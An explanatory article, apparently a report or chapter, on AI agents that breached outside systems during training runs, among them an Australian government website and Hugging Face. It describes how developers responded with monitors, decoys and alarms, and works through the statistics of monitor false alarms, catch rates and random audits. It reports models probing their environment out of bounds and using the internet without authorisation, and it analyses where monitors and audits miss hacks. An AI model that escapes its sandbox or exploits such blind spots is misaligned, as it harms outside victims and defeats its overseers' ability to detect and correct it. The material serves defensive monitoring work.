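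Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of breaches the search would catch. If it would catch 80% of them, a single breach would still have a one-in-five chance of going unnoticed.

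### What the companies changed

Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also set clearer rules about who can stop a run. On 27 June, the run had continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. Responders to the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

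OpenAI is also adding decoys and automated tests of its security controls. It knows the ground truth in both cases because it sets them up itself, as benchmark designers do when they plant shortcuts. An honest agent has little reason to touch a decoy, so an alarm triggered by a decoy is unlikely to be false.

By October, OpenAI had added real-time alarms for unauthorised internet use during training, and Kwon said the alarms had let it tell the government of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours. OpenAI had also promised to notify affected organisations before it fully understood an incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's search of old runs now reached back to November 2025. The search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI had informed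 more than 100 organisations of incidents.

The Australian government set up a taskforce and considered compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents. By late November, it was planning AI safety legislation for 2027. Compulsory reporting would help most in cases like Medicare, where the developer knows about a breach and the victim doesn't. It wouldn't reveal incidents that neither has noticed.

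### One real alarm in seven

As with the judge that graded responses from 0 to 10, most of a monitor's alarms can be false when hacks are rare. Suppose that 1% of runs are hacks, and that the monitor catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. For 10,000 runs, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
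| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are real, so if staff paused a run after every alarm, about six in seven pauses would interrupt honest work. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%.

Having a second monitor with the same error rates check the alarms could help. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would confirm 64 of the real alarms and only about 25 of the false ones, so about seven in ten confirmed alarms would be real. But two language models may well misread the same honest run in the same way, and the second monitor would then remove few of the false alarms.

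The number of alarms alone is not enough to determine how many hacks occurred. If the tasks change and the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 5.75%, the monitor will raise 575 alarms on 10,000 runs that contain no hacks. The dashboard would look the same if the rate had stayed at 5% and real hacks had caused the extra alarms. Someone has to investigate a sample of the alarms to tell the difference.

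Finding out that the monitor catches 80% of hacks takes even more work, because the other 20% are among the runs it did not flag. In this example, about one in every 470 unflagged runs contains a missed hack, so a team would need to check about 4,700 of them at random to find ten. Simulated attacks take less work, but they measure the catch rate only for attacks that somebody has thought of.

False alarms become a much bigger problem when incidents are very rare. In a search of a billion runs, a monitor that wrongly flagged only one honest run in 1,000 would raise about a million false alarms. A developer looking for something like the Medicare breach therefore needs a more specific signal, such as contact with a government website, to choose which runs to examine closely.

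### What 300 clean audits can establish

Audits can correct training, measure a monitor, and set an upper bound on the rate of hacks. If 1% of runs are hacks, 300 random audits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, so a developer who finds none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For larger samples, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean audits, so 3,000 clean audits give a bound of about 0.1%.

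Under this limit, a company with 10,000 runs a day could still have nearly 100 hacks every day. If the 300 audits found one hack, the limit would rise to about 1.6%. The limit also applies only if the audited runs were chosen at random. Three hundred clean audits of runs that a customer volunteered, or that staff found interesting, would not give a limit for the rest.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every hack. If the auditor recognises only half of them, 300 clean audits put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of recognisable hacks and about 2% on the rate of all hacks. No number of clean audits can bound the rate of a kind of hack that the auditor always accepts.

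Auditors' mistakes can also distort the monitor's measured catch rate. Suppose the team measured the 80% catch rate only on hacks that its auditors had found, and the auditors missed as many hacks as they found. If the monitor also missed every hack the auditors missed, its true catch rate would be 40%. The way staff handle alarms can introduce errors too. The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June decided that the run could continue. If a company recorded such decisions as "harmless" and used them to tune its monitor, it would train the monitor to ignore similar warning signs.

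A change in the tasks can make both results out of date, even if the auditor is perfect. Suppose agents move to unfamiliar software, where the monitor catches 40% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest runs. If 1% of runs are still hacks, only about one alarm in 26 is real. The 300 audits describe only the mixture of runs they were drawn from. If a tenth of those runs involved the new software, about 30 audits covered it, and finding no hacks in those 30 would only put an upper limit of a little under 10% on the hack rate there. If the agents started using the software after the audits, the audits put no limit on its hack rate.

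Agents can change as well as their tasks. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it found that out-of-bounds probing of the environment had become more common during the run. An accurate random audit early in that run could still have understated how often the model would do this by the end.
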